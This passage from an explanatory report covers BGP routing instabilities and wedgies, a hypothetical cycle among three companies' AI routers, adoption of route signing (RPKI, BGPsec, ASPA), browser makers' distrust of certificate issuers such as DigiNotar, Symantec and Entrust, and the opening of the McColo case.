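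Normally, network 3 receives the route to network 1 from network 4 and passes it on to network 2. Network 2 then sends traffic for network 1, its own customer, through networks 3 and 4, and the backup link stays idle.

Then the link between networks 1 and 4 fails. Networks 4 and 3 withdraw their routes, and network 2 switches to the backup link and announces that route to network 3, which passes it on to network 4. The backup works as network 1's operator intended.

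When the main link returns, 4 again offers 3 its route. But 3 now has a route through its customer, 2, and prefers it to a route through a peer. So 3 doesn't switch, and 2 never receives notice that the main link is working. Traffic from 2 and 3 keeps arriving over the backup link, which may be slower or more expensive.

Network 3 follows Gao and Rexford's recommendations. Network 2 doesn't, because its customer asked it to rank a customer route below a provider route. Gao and Rexford allow backup links only if networks rank routes over those links last, but Network 3's operator doesn't know that this route is a backup.

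Network 1 can escape this state by shutting down its session with network 2, even though that session is carrying traffic. Network 3 then switches to the route through network 4 and announces that route to network 2. Network 1 can then reopen the session.

A second backup provider makes this kind of stuck routing harder to undo. Suppose network 1 also buys backup service from network 5, which is a customer of 3 and a peer of 2. After the main link fails and returns, traffic arrives through 2. If network 1 resets its session with 2, the traffic moves to 5, and resetting the session with 5 later would only move it back. To return traffic to the main link, both sessions have to be down at the same time, although only one is carrying traffic. *BGP Wedgies, and how to avoid them* (Griffin, 2018), a talk to network operators, notes that someone would have to persuade 1 and 5 to reset a session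 that had no active route.

The cause is how networks 2, 3 and 5 rank routes, and some of these networks have no contract with network 1. Griffin and Huston conclude that no single operator has enough local information to identify the cause or plan a recovery. They also warn that an attacker who can briefly interrupt a session could trigger a wedgie that lasts long after the interruption.

Under Griffin's preventive rule, a network that receives a "backup only" request passes an equivalent request to its other neighbors. If network 2 did this and network 3 honored the request, the intended routing would be the only stable one. This requires work from networks 2 and 3 but mostly benefits network 1.

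### How often this happens

There is little evidence on how often policy conflicts make internet routing unstable. In 2001, Gao and Rexford thought that common business practice might explain why these conflicts had not yet caused persistent oscillation. A year later, Griffin and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether such conflicts had caused any of the instability researchers had observed.

Later measurements found much instability but did not establish its cause. *Long-Lasting Sequences of BGP Updates* (Candela, 2021) examined about 30 billion updates from 172 observation points. Almost 30% of the updates belonged to sequences lasting more than a week, and those sequences involved about a quarter of all prefixes. Policy oscillations may have caused some of them, but faulty equipment and unstable links can also produce long sequences. APNIC's *BGP in 2021* (2022) suggested only that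 route oscillation "may be" behind the unusually noisy routing of IPv6, the newer type of internet address.

Wedgies are even harder to count because they generate no stream of updates. A route collector records an ordinary, stable route, with no sign that network 1's operator wanted a different one.

Networks also appear to follow the Gao and Rexford conditions less closely than they once did. Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues (2023), in *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies*, found that business relationships now influence route choice less. According to RIPE's slides on the study, preferences were consistent with Gao and Rexford in 83% of cases, down from more than 99% in an earlier study. For routes through peers, the figure was 59%. An oscillation also requires the preferences to form a cycle, so a departure from the conditions does not cause one by itself.

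*BGP Vortex* (Stöger, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could create such a circle on purpose. Many large networks let customers attach requests to a route, such as to lower its ranking or withhold it from certain neighbors. With three valid announcements containing such requests, an attacker could create a "vortex", in which three connected networks switch endlessly between two routes and the resulting updates spread outward. A summary also titled *BGP Vortex* (Stöger, 2026) reports that 21 of the 30 largest networks support both kinds of request. The team estimates that triggering every vortex they identified could affect up to 96% of networks, with a median of 5,200 to 32,000 updates a second instead of the usual 2.3. In a small laboratory network, one vortex delayed the spread of new routes by up to 40 seconds and caused outages of about 37 seconds.

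The estimate for the whole internet is a calculation, and the outages occurred only in the laboratory. In *mitigations for the BGP vortex attack* (2025), a discussion on the NANOG mailing list for network operators, one member called the attack theoretically possible but "highly implausible", partly because an attacker would have to pay for connections to three particular networks. Another replied that a single connection to a smaller provider might be enough. Checking that announcements are genuine would not stop a vortex because, as LACNIC explains, the attack uses standard features of BGP. Stöger recommends checking whether the requests a network accepts could make it violate the Gao and Rexford conditions.

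### A constructed example with three AI routers

The same circle could form among AI services. The following example is an illustration and does not describe a real incident.

Companies P, Q and R each run a router and a specialist that reviews contracts. P's router rates R's specialist above P's own, R's router rates Q's above R's own, and Q's router rates P's above Q's own. The hardware needed to keep a specialist loaded is expensive, so each company runs its own only while its own router is using it, and sells spare capacity to the others.

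Suppose P and R use their own specialists and Q uses P's. P's router detects that R's specialist is available and moves P's work there, so P shuts its own specialist down. Q loses the service it was using and starts its own specialist. R's router then detects that Q's specialist is available and moves R's work there, so R shuts its own down. P, which was using R's specialist, has to restart its own. Q moves back to P's specialist and shuts its own down, so R has to restart its own. All three companies are then back where they began, as in BAD GADGET.

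Customers would face delays and interrupted reviews, and might pay twice for the same work. Each company would see in its logs that it had responded correctly when another company's service disappeared. As in Wang and colleagues' proposal for BGP, one company could end the cycle by keeping its specialist available to outsiders while using someone else's. But it would have to pay for the idle hardware, and would need some reason to suspect that its own shutdowns contributed to the problem.

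The example assumes that the routers' preferences stay fixed. Griffin and colleagues note that a BGP network must always choose its best available route, so it can change its behavior only by changing its rankings. An AI router may update its ratings after every job. If P's router lowered its rating of R's specialist for repeatedly becoming unavailable, it would soon stop switching and the cycle would end. But learning doesn't guarantee stability. If all three routers rated services by recent speed, they might all switch to the fastest one at once, slow it down and then all switch away.

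The cycle also requires routers to keep reassessing where they send work. A router that chooses a service once for each short request cannot interrupt that request by switching services, though it may send the next one elsewhere. The cycle is more plausible when a router can move long jobs partway through, or when it reviews its default service every few minutes.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that a specialist becomes unavailable when its owner stops using it. Many AI services are for sale to anyone at any time, whether or not their owners use them. With such services, P, Q and R could each use their first choice indefinitely. The risk is greater where capacity is scarce or where a router offers others only the services it currently uses.

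## Route signing: why a known fix took decades

Signatures can help a distant network recognize a false route, even if that network knows neither the culprit nor the victim. They can't settle a conflict between policies, because every announcement in a BAD GADGET is true. Engineers can sign a record of which network may announce a prefix and a record of the path the announcement took. A design for signing paths, S-BGP, appeared in 2000. By late 2026, about 70% of announced prefixes had a valid origin record, but almost nobody signed paths.

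### Signing the origin

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) is a system of signed records about internet addresses. The five regional registries at the top of the system allocate addresses and certify who holds them. A holder can then publish a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), which lists a prefix, the network that may announce it, and the longest prefix that network may announce within it.

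Other networks use these records for route origin validation. Each network runs a validator, a program that downloads the records, checks the signatures and gives the network's routers a plain list of permitted announcements. *SoK* (2024), a review of RPKI security, explains that the routers themselves do no cryptography, so operators don't need new hardware.

An announcement is valid if it matches a ROA. It is invalid if a ROA covers the addresses but the origin is wrong or the prefix is too long, and "not found" if no ROA covers the addresses. A validating network rejects invalid routes but accepts "not found" ones. On the NANOG list in February 2026, one operator estimated that networks were years away from being able to reject "not found" routes, because more than 95% of prefixes would first need a ROA.

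A ROA for YouTube's /22 would have made Pakistan Telecom's /24 invalid. But if it permitted nothing longer than a /22, validating networks would also have rejected the /24 that YouTube announced in its own defense. A holder can permit smaller blocks in advance, but this helps an attacker who forges the origin. Amazon's ROA permitted prefixes as long as a /24 in August 2022, when an attacker announced one of its /24s with an Amazon network number at the end of the path. The route counted as valid, and traffic went to the attacker because routers prefer the longest matching prefix. According to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, the attacker used the addresses to show a fake website to customers of Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service, and stole about $235,000.

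### Signing the path, or checking that it is plausible

BGPsec, which became a standard (RFC 8205) in 2017, works much like S-BGP. Each network signs the announcement together with the number of the neighbor that will receive it, and adds this signature to the earlier ones. A network therefore can't claim to have received a route that its neighbor never sent it. Unlike origin validation, BGPsec requires routers to handle signatures as announcements arrive and leave.

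Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) is a less demanding check that uses the RPKI. Each network publishes a signed list of its providers, which other networks use to test whether a path makes commercial sense. A normal path goes up from customers to providers, crosses at most one link between peers, and then goes down to customers. A path that goes down and then up is a leak. The lists contain much the same information as the registry that Gao and Rexford suggested in 2001 for finding circles of providers.

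A hypothetical example with five networks shows the differences. Networks 2 and 3 are large carriers that peer with each other and have no providers. Network 1 is a university that buys service from network 2, and networks 4 and 5 each buy service from both carriers. All five publish both kinds of record and use BGPsec. The paths below list the most recent network first and the origin last.

| Bad announcement | Origin validation | BGPsec path check | ASPA |
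|---|---|---|---|
| 4 announces the university's prefix to 3 as its own (path: 4) | Invalid, because the ROA lists network 1 | Passes, because 4 signed its own announcement | Passes, because there is no link to check |
| 4 claims to 3 that it has a direct link to the university (path: 4, 1) | Valid | Invalid, because 1 never signed an announcement to 4 | Invalid, because 4 is not a provider of 1 |
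| 4 leaks 2's genuine route to 3 (path: 4, 2, 1) | Valid | Passes, because every signature is genuine | Invalid, because 4 is not a provider of 2 |
| 3 claims to its customer 5 that it has a direct link to the university (path: 3, 1) | Valid | Invalid, because 1 never signed an announcement to 3 | Passes, because 3 could be a peer of 1 |

Without these checks, network 3 would normally prefer any of the first three routes to the genuine one, because those three come from a customer. Caletka (2026), in training slides for RIPE NCC, works through a leak like the one in the third row.

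ASPA also needs less cooperation than BGPsec. Network 3 can reject the leak using only network 2's list of providers, and the false direct link using only the university's list. Network 4 doesn't have to take part in either case.

The signatures in this example would not stop network 4 from flooding its neighbors with genuine but needless routes. APNIC's *Beyond origin validation* (2026) calculates that the holder of a single IPv6 /29 could announce 524,288 separate /48s, more than twice the roughly 219,000 entries in the whole IPv6 routing table. Operators usually defend against this by limiting the number of routes they accept from each neighbor, but they set the limits loosely to allow for growth. According to the article, attackers are likely to turn to methods like this as origin validation makes ordinary hijacks less rewarding.

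### Adoption from 2006 to late 2026

The IETF, the internet's main standards body, began work on the RPKI in 2006, and the registries issued the first certificates in 2011, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes*. The core standard followed in 2012. Most IPv6 routes had a ROA by late 2023. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) reports that more than half of IPv4 routes had one by May 1, 2024, as measured by the RPKI Monitor of NIST, the US standards institute.

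IPinfo found that the share of announced prefixes with a valid origin rose by three or four percentage points a year until September 2025, then by 16 points in the following year. China's national registry was the main cause of the jump. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that the registry began publishing ROAs for the country's large carriers in April 2026 and had raised China's coverage from 4% to 81% by July. The count in APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) predates this change.

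| Date | Figure | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 14, 2026 | 59% | IPv4 prefixes with a valid ROA, as seen from Japan | APNIC |
| July 2026 | 77%, up from 55% | ROA coverage of routes in the Asia-Pacific region, on the NIST RPKI Monitor | Kentik |
| July 26, 2026 | 67% | All announced prefixes that have a ROA | Ipregistry, from Hurricane Electric |
| September 28, 2026 | 70% | All announced prefixes whose origin is valid | IPinfo |
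| September 28, 2026 | 65% | IPv4 addresses in valid routes | IPinfo |
| Published July 2026 | 12.3% | Networks that origin validation fully protects | Ipregistry, from RIPE Labs |
| Published July 2026 | 36.2% | Networks that do not validate at all | Ipregistry, from RIPE Labs |
| July 26, 2026 | 2.5% | Networks that have published an ASPA list | Ipregistry, from Hurricane Electric |

BGPsec has no comparable figure because it remains essentially unused nine years after its standard appeared. ASPA is much younger. RIPE NCC added it to its online dashboard on November 26, 2025 (Bruijnzeels, 2025, *ASPA support added to the RIPE NCC RPKI Dashboard*), and ARIN, the North American registry, followed in January. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counted lists for about 0.5% of networks, so the share grew fivefold in roughly five months. These figures count networks that publish a list,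 but those networks may not check anyone else's.

Only one network in eight is fully protected by origin validation, yet invalid routes hardly spread, because a large carrier that rejects a route also keeps it from many networks that don't validate. IPinfo found that 596 of the internet routers that feed public collectors carry a typical valid prefix, while only two carry a typical invalid one. This comparison probably overstates the effect, since some invalid routes are local mistakes that would never have spread far. Kentik had earlier estimated a smaller effect, with invalid routes rarely reaching more than a third of the internet.

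### Who pays and who benefits

A ROA protects its publisher only if other networks validate routes against it, and validation is useful only where address holders have published ROAs. The first networks to do either therefore gained little. Much of the benefit of validation also goes to other networks, as it does with filtering customers' routes. Browser makers later forced websites to adopt encryption, but no company could force networks to publish ROAs or validate routes.

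Origin validation can spread gradually, because one large carrier that validates protects every network that connects through it. But BGPsec works only if every network on a path uses it; otherwise the announcement travels as ordinary BGP. If half of all networks adopted BGPsec at random, a path through four networks would be fully signed only one time in 16.

Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, asked how much path signing would add once every network had origin validation. They simulated attacks on a 2012 map of the internet with 39,056 networks. In each attack, one network falsely claimed a direct link to the victim, as in the second row of the five-network example. They measured the share of other networks whose traffic still went to the victim, averaged over possible attackers and victims.

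Origin validation alone gave a score of at least 60%. It forces the attacker to put the victim's number at the end of the path, which makes the false route one step longer, and many networks choose the shorter, genuine route.

The value of path signing depended on how networks ranked signed routes. An operator can prefer a signed route whatever it costs, prefer it only among routes that are equally good for business, or prefer it only among routes that are also equally long. In a survey of 100 operators, 10% chose the first policy, 20% the second and 41% the third, and the rest did not answer.

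Under the third and most popular policy, the score could not exceed 75% no matter which networks adopted path signing, so the gain was at most 15 percentage points. Under the second policy, the maximum gain was 29 points. Under the first, path signing could in principle protect almost everyone.

Realistic deployments brought smaller gains. Lychev and colleagues modeled a case in which half of all networks adopted path signing: the 13 largest carriers, the next 100, and all of their customers that had no customers of their own. The gain was about 24 points if security came first, and much smaller under the other two policies. When only the 13 largest carriers and their customers of this kind adopted it, about a fifth of all networks, the gain was below 0.2 points under the two more popular policies.

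The main reason is the downgrade attack, in which a network with a signed route switches to a false, unsigned one. In one example, a web-hosting company has a signed route to the carrier Level 3, which it pays for service. The attacker claims a direct link to Level 3, and the false route reaches the hosting company through a peer that carries the company's traffic for free. The company ranks cost above security, so it takes the false route. Most networks reach the largest carriers over links they pay for, which makes those carriers especially hard to protect.

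Path signing could even harm networks that had not adopted it. In another simulated case, the provider of a small Polish network adopts path signing and switches from a two-step route to a signed five-step route. The Polish network's genuine route is now six steps long, so it chooses the attacker's five-step route instead.

Neighboring networks that give signed routes different priorities can also create a "wedgie", a stable but unintended routing state that is hard to undo. Lychev and colleagues proved that routing settles on a single outcome if every network gives security the same priority, but operators would have to agree on that priority.

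The exact percentages depend on an old map and on standard assumptions about business preferences, which networks now follow less closely. When Lychev and colleagues added more than 550,000 possible peering links to the map, the main trends remained. They also assumed complete origin validation, which the internet still lacks. Their result supports finishing that work first, but it doesn't prove that every kind of path check is not worthwhile. They did not test ASPA.

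### What moved origin validation

Origin validation spread once a few companies that carry much of the internet's traffic began to reject invalid routes. Noction's *RPKI invalid routes* reports that most large carriers, internet exchanges and the biggest cloud companies now reject them. These rejections gave address holders a reason to publish ROAs.

Publishing also became easier because registries now offer online dashboards, so a holder doesn't have to run its own certificate system. On the checking side, *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) cites a measurement in which three validators, Routinator, rpki-client and FORT, accounted for 98% of use.

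Customers can put pressure on their providers too. In 2020 Cloudflare launched a public test that tries to load one page over a valid route and another over an invalid one, then offers the visitor a ready-made tweet about the provider. One user in Hacker News' *Is BGP safe yet?* discussion reported that a French provider passed the live test but was still marked unsafe on the site's list. Nobody seems to have measured how many providers changed their practices because of such pressure.

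One registry published most of China's new permissions. Its total rose from 2,336 to 95,535 between April 1 and July 20, 2026, and a single ROA grew from 69 permissions to 19,975. IPinfo attributes almost 60% of the year's worldwide gain, counted by addresses, to China. Adoption that depends on thousands of separate decisions can therefore move quickly when one organization can make many of them.

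### US government action since 2024

The US government has pursued route security both by regulating broadband providers and through its own networks and purchases. The FCC (2024), the US telecommunications regulator, proposed in June of that year that all broadband providers write confidential plans for securing BGP, and that the largest also publish quarterly progress data.

The proposal has not become a rule. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (August 2026) lists it under "Long-Term Actions". Meanwhile, the agency has moved away from broad security duties. It voted 2-1 to revoke a separate ruling that had required carriers to secure their networks (TechSpot, *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty*), and presented that decision as a preference for targeted rules (FCC, 2025).

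The second approach is still in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14144 of January 2025 gave civilian agencies 120 days to publish ROAs for their addresses (Federal Register, 2025). It also started work on contract terms that would require the agencies' internet providers to publish ROAs and reject invalid routes. President Trump's order of June 2025 removed a requirement for new NIST guidance and a sentence describing BGP as vulnerable, but kept the provisions on ROAs and contracts (Federal Register, 2025). The contract terms could influence providers that want federal business, but they don't bind other providers.

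### The case against faster adoption

Errors in signed route records, called ROAs, can disconnect the people the records are meant to protect. North Korea's internet consists of four /24 blocks, and Kentik reports that a misconfigured ROA for them took the whole country offline. Such errors are also common among ordinary operators. IPinfo found that the Italian carrier WIND TRE was announcing 34 routes that its own ROAs did not allow. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that a wrong network number is now the most common reason for an invalid route in the Asia-Pacific region. It advises networks to monitor invalid routes first, then block some, and only later block all.

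ASPA lists create a similar risk, because an operator may forget to list a backup provider that appears in no public record until the main link fails. Other networks would then reject the backup route when the operator needed it. Bruijnzeels (2026) advises operators who are unsure of their providers, or unable to keep the list current, not to publish one.

Validators add another point of failure. *Your Router Trusts Its Validator. But Who's Watching the Validator?* (2026) warns that the chain from the registries' records to a network's internet routers often breaks silently. If the validator's list of authorized routes disappears, the network accepts false routes again without any visible outage. If the list is out of date, the network may reject a change that the address holder has authorized. One validator, Routinator, accounts for 72% of use, so a serious bug in it could affect many networks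 at once.

Some records also need constant renewal. *pqRPKI* (2026) cites measured validity periods from about eight hours at ARIN to three days at LACNIC. A registry that stayed offline for longer than its records' validity period could leave its members' routes without protection. In most cases those routes would become "not found", so networks would still accept them.

The evidence so far suggests that changes to the records do little to destabilize routing, another concern critics have raised. Domain Brief's *RPKI verursacht weniger als ein Prozent der BGP-Updates* summarizes a study by Quinzi, Pelsser and Di Battista, who attributed 0.116% of IPv4 route updates in August 2025 to such changes. Their method tends to overcount, but the share they measured was up from 0.069% in May 2024.

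The concern about the registries' new power is harder to dismiss. A registry could publish a record stating that no network may announce a holder's addresses, and every validating network would then reject the holder's routes. A government or court with authority over the registry could order this. Operators can override the records on their own equipment, but thousands of them would have to do so to restore full service. Withdrawing the holder's certificate has a milder effect, because the routes normally become "not found" and keep working.

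The registries' own root certificates were also a weak point. Domain Brief's *Zwei neue RFCs sichern Routing-Datenbanken und RPKI-Zertifikate besser ab* reports that old root certificates, some valid for up to 100 years, cannot be revoked, so an attacker could try to make a validator accept an outdated one. A standard published in November 2026 requires validators to prefer the most recently issued certificate.

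## Web certificates: a fix that browser makers could force

Many independent organizations issue the certificates that identify websites, and nobody owns the system they form. Browser makers have removed large issuers within months or a few years, whereas route signing took decades. Browser makers can do this because almost everyone reaches websites through a browser, and a browser can refuse to connect.

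### How a certificate vouches for a website

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the server sends a certificate, which states that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the bank's domain name. A certificate authority, or issuer, signs the certificate. The browser checks that the server holds the matching private key and that the signature leads back to an issuer on the browser's built-in list. If both checks pass, the browser opens an encrypted HTTPS connection.

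Any issuer on the list can normally vouch for any domain. Even if a bank chooses a careful issuer, an attacker can impersonate the bank by obtaining a certificate in its name from a careless one and drawing its visitors to another server, for instance with a false route. So one bad issuer endangers every site. Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft each decide which issuers their software trusts.

### DigiNotar, 2011

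DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate issuer whose customers included the Dutch government. The security firm Fox-IT investigated its collapse and reported in *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) that an intruder entered its web servers on June 17, 2011, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on July 19, after a broken routine check started working again. It revoked the false certificates it found, hired a security firm and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the breach.

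It had missed a certificate that covered Google's sites. In August someone used that certificate to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. On August 28 a customer of an Iranian internet provider asked on a Google support forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. A browser without that check would have accepted the false certificate.

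Mozilla removed DigiNotar from its software within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were using them. Fox-IT identified 531, but the intruder had tampered with the logs. Because there could have been more, Mozilla could not simply block the bad certificates.

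At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for government services. It dropped the exemption when the government's audit found that they might not be safe either. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20. The company's customers had to find another issuer, and nobody could undo the interception of Iranian users' traffic.

Earlier that year another issuer, Comodo, had issued false certificates. It reported them immediately, and Mozilla blocked the certificates but kept Comodo on its list. This gave issuers a reason to report their mistakes, although one reader of Mozilla's announcement described Comodo as one of the "too-big-to-fail" issuers.

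### Certificate Transparency

Chrome's extra check helped only because the attacker had targeted Google. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, which became an experimental internet standard in 2013, so that any domain owner could discover false certificates. It uses logs that anyone can read and that their operators can only add to.

An issuer sends each new certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Browsers that enforce the system reject a certificate that arrives with too few timestamps.

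The design also guards against a log operator who secretly deletes an entry. The log's software computes a short fingerprint of every entry, combines them into a single fingerprint and signs it. Removing or changing an old entry would change the combined fingerprint, so anyone who saved an earlier one can check that the current log still contains everything it did then.

A log does not show whether the domain's owner requested a certificate, so someone who knows has to check. BGP's route collectors have the same limitation. But the collectors receive only the data that volunteers send, while browsers reject certificates that issuers fail to log.

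Chrome made logging compulsory in stages. It began in 2015 with extended validation (EV) certificates, for which the issuer also checks an organization's legal identity. It then extended the requirement to all certificates issued after April 2018. Apple followed later that year, and Firefox in 2025.

### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

In 2015, Google found that Symantec, one of the largest issuers, had created a test certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec's first report disclosed 23 such certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) says that Google found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec then found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google required Symantec to log every certificate from June 2016, almost two years before other issuers had to.

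In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, searched the logs for words such as "test" and reported about 270 suspicious certificates from several issuers. Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a Korean partner that it allowed to approve certificates. Symantec's software had flagged these requests, but CrossCert's managers overrode the warnings. Auditors had examined only part of CrossCert's work, for budgetary reasons, and had failed to disclose this.

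Other issuers could search the same logs for their own mistakes. Within eight days, *Test Certificates* (Rowley, 2017) reported that DigiCert, a rival of Symantec, had found 28 certificates under its own authority that Verizon needed to revoke.

As Google asked more questions, the number of Symantec certificates in doubt grew from 127 to at least 30,000. Google concluded that Symantec had let at least four outside organizations issue certificates without enough supervision. CircleID reported that Symantec "strongly" objected to Google's action. Symantec also said it had no evidence of faulty certificates from three of the four organizations.

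Distrusting Symantec's certificates immediately would have broken a large part of the web. Symantec had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in early 2015, and its certificates accounted for 42% of the checks that Firefox made. In March 2017 Google proposed gradually reducing the maximum lifetime it would accept for them to nine months. After four months of public argument, it chose a two-stage phase-out instead. *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set April 2018 as the date for distrusting certificates issued before June 2016, when full logging began, and October 2018 for the rest.

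*Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) suggested to Mozilla's community that the first stage of distrust begin in December 2017. But moving before Google would have broken sites in Firefox first, and Mozilla settled on May 2018. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use* reports that in July 2018, 3.5% of the million most popular sites still had certificates that browsers would soon reject. According to Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*, the figure was still well over 1% when Mozilla postponed its final stage by one Firefox release, even though replacements were free.

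Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert for about $950 million and a roughly 30% stake in DigiCert (Symantec, 2017). Site operators had to replace the certificates.

### Entrust, 2024

In March 2024 Ryan Dickson of Google's Chrome team told Entrust, another long-established issuer, that some of its EV certificates lacked a required link to its policy document. The error affected about 26,668 certificates. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) records that Entrust saw no security risk, at first kept issuing the faulty certificates, and proposed changing the rule. Industry rules gave Entrust five days to revoke them, but by May 1 it had revoked 55%.

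Mozilla considered the original faults "relatively minor" but Entrust's response poor, and asked for a full report. When Entrust delivered it in June, members of Mozilla's public mailing list compared it with seven promises Entrust had made after similar failures in 2020. One member found that Entrust had presented several of the old promises as new plans. Another objected that Entrust had been charging customers extra for automated renewal, which would have made it easier to replace certificates quickly.

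Google announced on June 27 that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after November 11, but sites could keep their existing ones until they expired. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments, and does not allege an attack.

Certificate Transparency made this gentler penalty easier to enforce. An issuer could evade a cut-off date by backdating its certificates, so Chrome relies on the timestamps from the logs. When Mozilla developers discussed a date limit for DigiNotar's certificates in 2011, one of them, Daniel Veditz, acknowledged that an attacker with enough access could forge the dates.

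Some disruption remained. In *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, Ayer (2024) warned that many programs besides Firefox rely on Mozilla's list. In January 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, another issuer. That September, Sectigo (2025) reported that it had finished moving more than half a million certificates.

| Issuer | First public evidence | Who decided | Time from that evidence to distrust | Who bore the cost |
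|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | A user's question about a Chrome warning | Browser makers and the Dutch government | About a week | Iranian users, DigiNotar's customers and its owner |
| Symantec | An outsider's search of the logs | Google and Mozilla, later Apple | 21 months in Chrome | Mostly site operators; Symantec sold the business |
| Entrust | Public incident reports | Google, then Mozilla | About 8 months, for new certificates only | Entrust, and customers who had to switch at renewal |

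### Free certificates and browser warnings

Removing bad issuers protects only sites that use certificates, and in 2015 most did not. Certificates usually cost money (Veditz put DigiNotar's price at about a thousand euros), and someone had to install and renew them by hand.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit issuer that opened to the public in December 2015, provides certificates for free. A program on the web server requests a certificate and receives a random value, which it publishes on the site to prove that it controls the domain. Let's Encrypt checks the value and issues the certificate. Certificates normally last 90 days, and the program repeats the process before they expire. There is now a proposal for a similar service that would issue identities to AI agents.

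Browser makers added to the pressure on websites to encrypt their pages. In January 2017 Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

Firefox loaded about 40% of pages over HTTPS in late 2015, 58% in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020. Between June 2017 and February 2020, the number of websites using Let's Encrypt rose from 46 million to 192 million. Google's figures for Chrome are higher, at 95% to 99% since about 2020, and in October 2025 Google wrote that growth had leveled off. Free certificates and browser warnings spread during the same years, so these figures don't show how much effect each had.

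Automation also makes it easier to remove an issuer. In 2025 issuers and browser makers voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by 2029, and the limit has been 200 days since March 2026. When certificates expire quickly, a browser maker can stop trusting an issuer's new certificates and wait only a short time for the old ones to expire. Google had made much the same argument for its nine-month limit on Symantec.

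### Gmail and Yahoo's rules for bulk email

Large mailbox providers have similar power over email, where a sender can easily forge the "From" address. Domain owners have long been able to publish a list of servers allowed to send their mail (SPF), sign their messages (DKIM) and tell recipients what to do with mail that fails these checks (DMARC). Many didn't, because the protection depended on recipients running these checks.

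In February 2024 Gmail and Yahoo began requiring all three from bulk senders, which Gmail defines as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to its users. Bulk senders must also offer one-click unsubscribing for marketing mail and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and that 265 billion fewer were sent in 2024. These figures measure compliance, and the reduction in fraud may be smaller, since spammers can authenticate mail from their own domains.

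### Who can overrule a browser maker?

When Mozilla removed DigiNotar, a reader named Ken Dawber objected that Mozilla had acted as "judge, jury and executioner". He argued that an outside body should decide such cases, and that a competent organization could have run DigiNotar in the meantime, sparing its innocent customers. Veditz replied that a new manager could not recall the unknown false certificates already in circulation. He added that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser.

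The second part of this reply is weaker when the browser is Chrome. Few businesses would use a certificate that fails for most of their visitors, so Google alone can end an issuer's public certificate business. Google also has a stake in these decisions, since it owns many of the sites that false certificates threaten and now runs its own issuer. In the 2017 discussion, a customer of StartCom, an issuer Google had stopped trusting, complained that his websites had suffered for StartCom's misconduct and that other issuers charged at least ten times as much.

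Defenders of the system point to its public rules and records. Issuers and browser makers jointly write the basic requirements in an industry group, the CA/Browser Forum. Issuers must report their failures publicly, and Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla News*, counted 136 such reports open at some point between January 1 and May 20 of that year. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* sets out each accusation with Symantec's answer. Several of its conclusions partly favor Symantec, including one that a software flaw was not "particularly severe".

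Public discussion also led Google to postpone the date it would start rejecting old Symantec certificates, from August 2017 to April 2018. Browser makers have another reason to be cautious, since users often blame the browser when a site stops working. This caution favors large issuers. Browser makers could remove DigiNotar in days partly because it was small, although the attack on its certificates also made its case more urgent than Symantec's.

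Even with these constraints, the browser maker makes the final decision. Google opened its Symantec proposal to a public process that normally ends with formal approval by designated reviewers, but it skipped that approval and treated the matter as a "product-level decision". In 2017 Google noted that Apple and Microsoft did not announce changes in trust before making them. An issuer can dispute the facts in public, but no independent body can order a browser maker to trust it again.

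## How network operators cut off a harmful network

No single carrier can remove a network from the internet, whereas a browser maker can end a certificate issuer's business by itself. A carrier can only close its own connections, and the network can then buy service from a competitor. A harmful network therefore goes offline only when every carrier that links it to the rest of the internet has stopped serving it. Operators have cut off networks this way several times without a court order.

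### McColo, 2008

McColo was a hosting company with servers in San Jose, California. Some of its customers used those servers to control botnets, which are large groups of infected computers that receive instructions from a central server. The infected computers sent spam from all over the world, and the servers at McColo only supplied the instructions on what to send.

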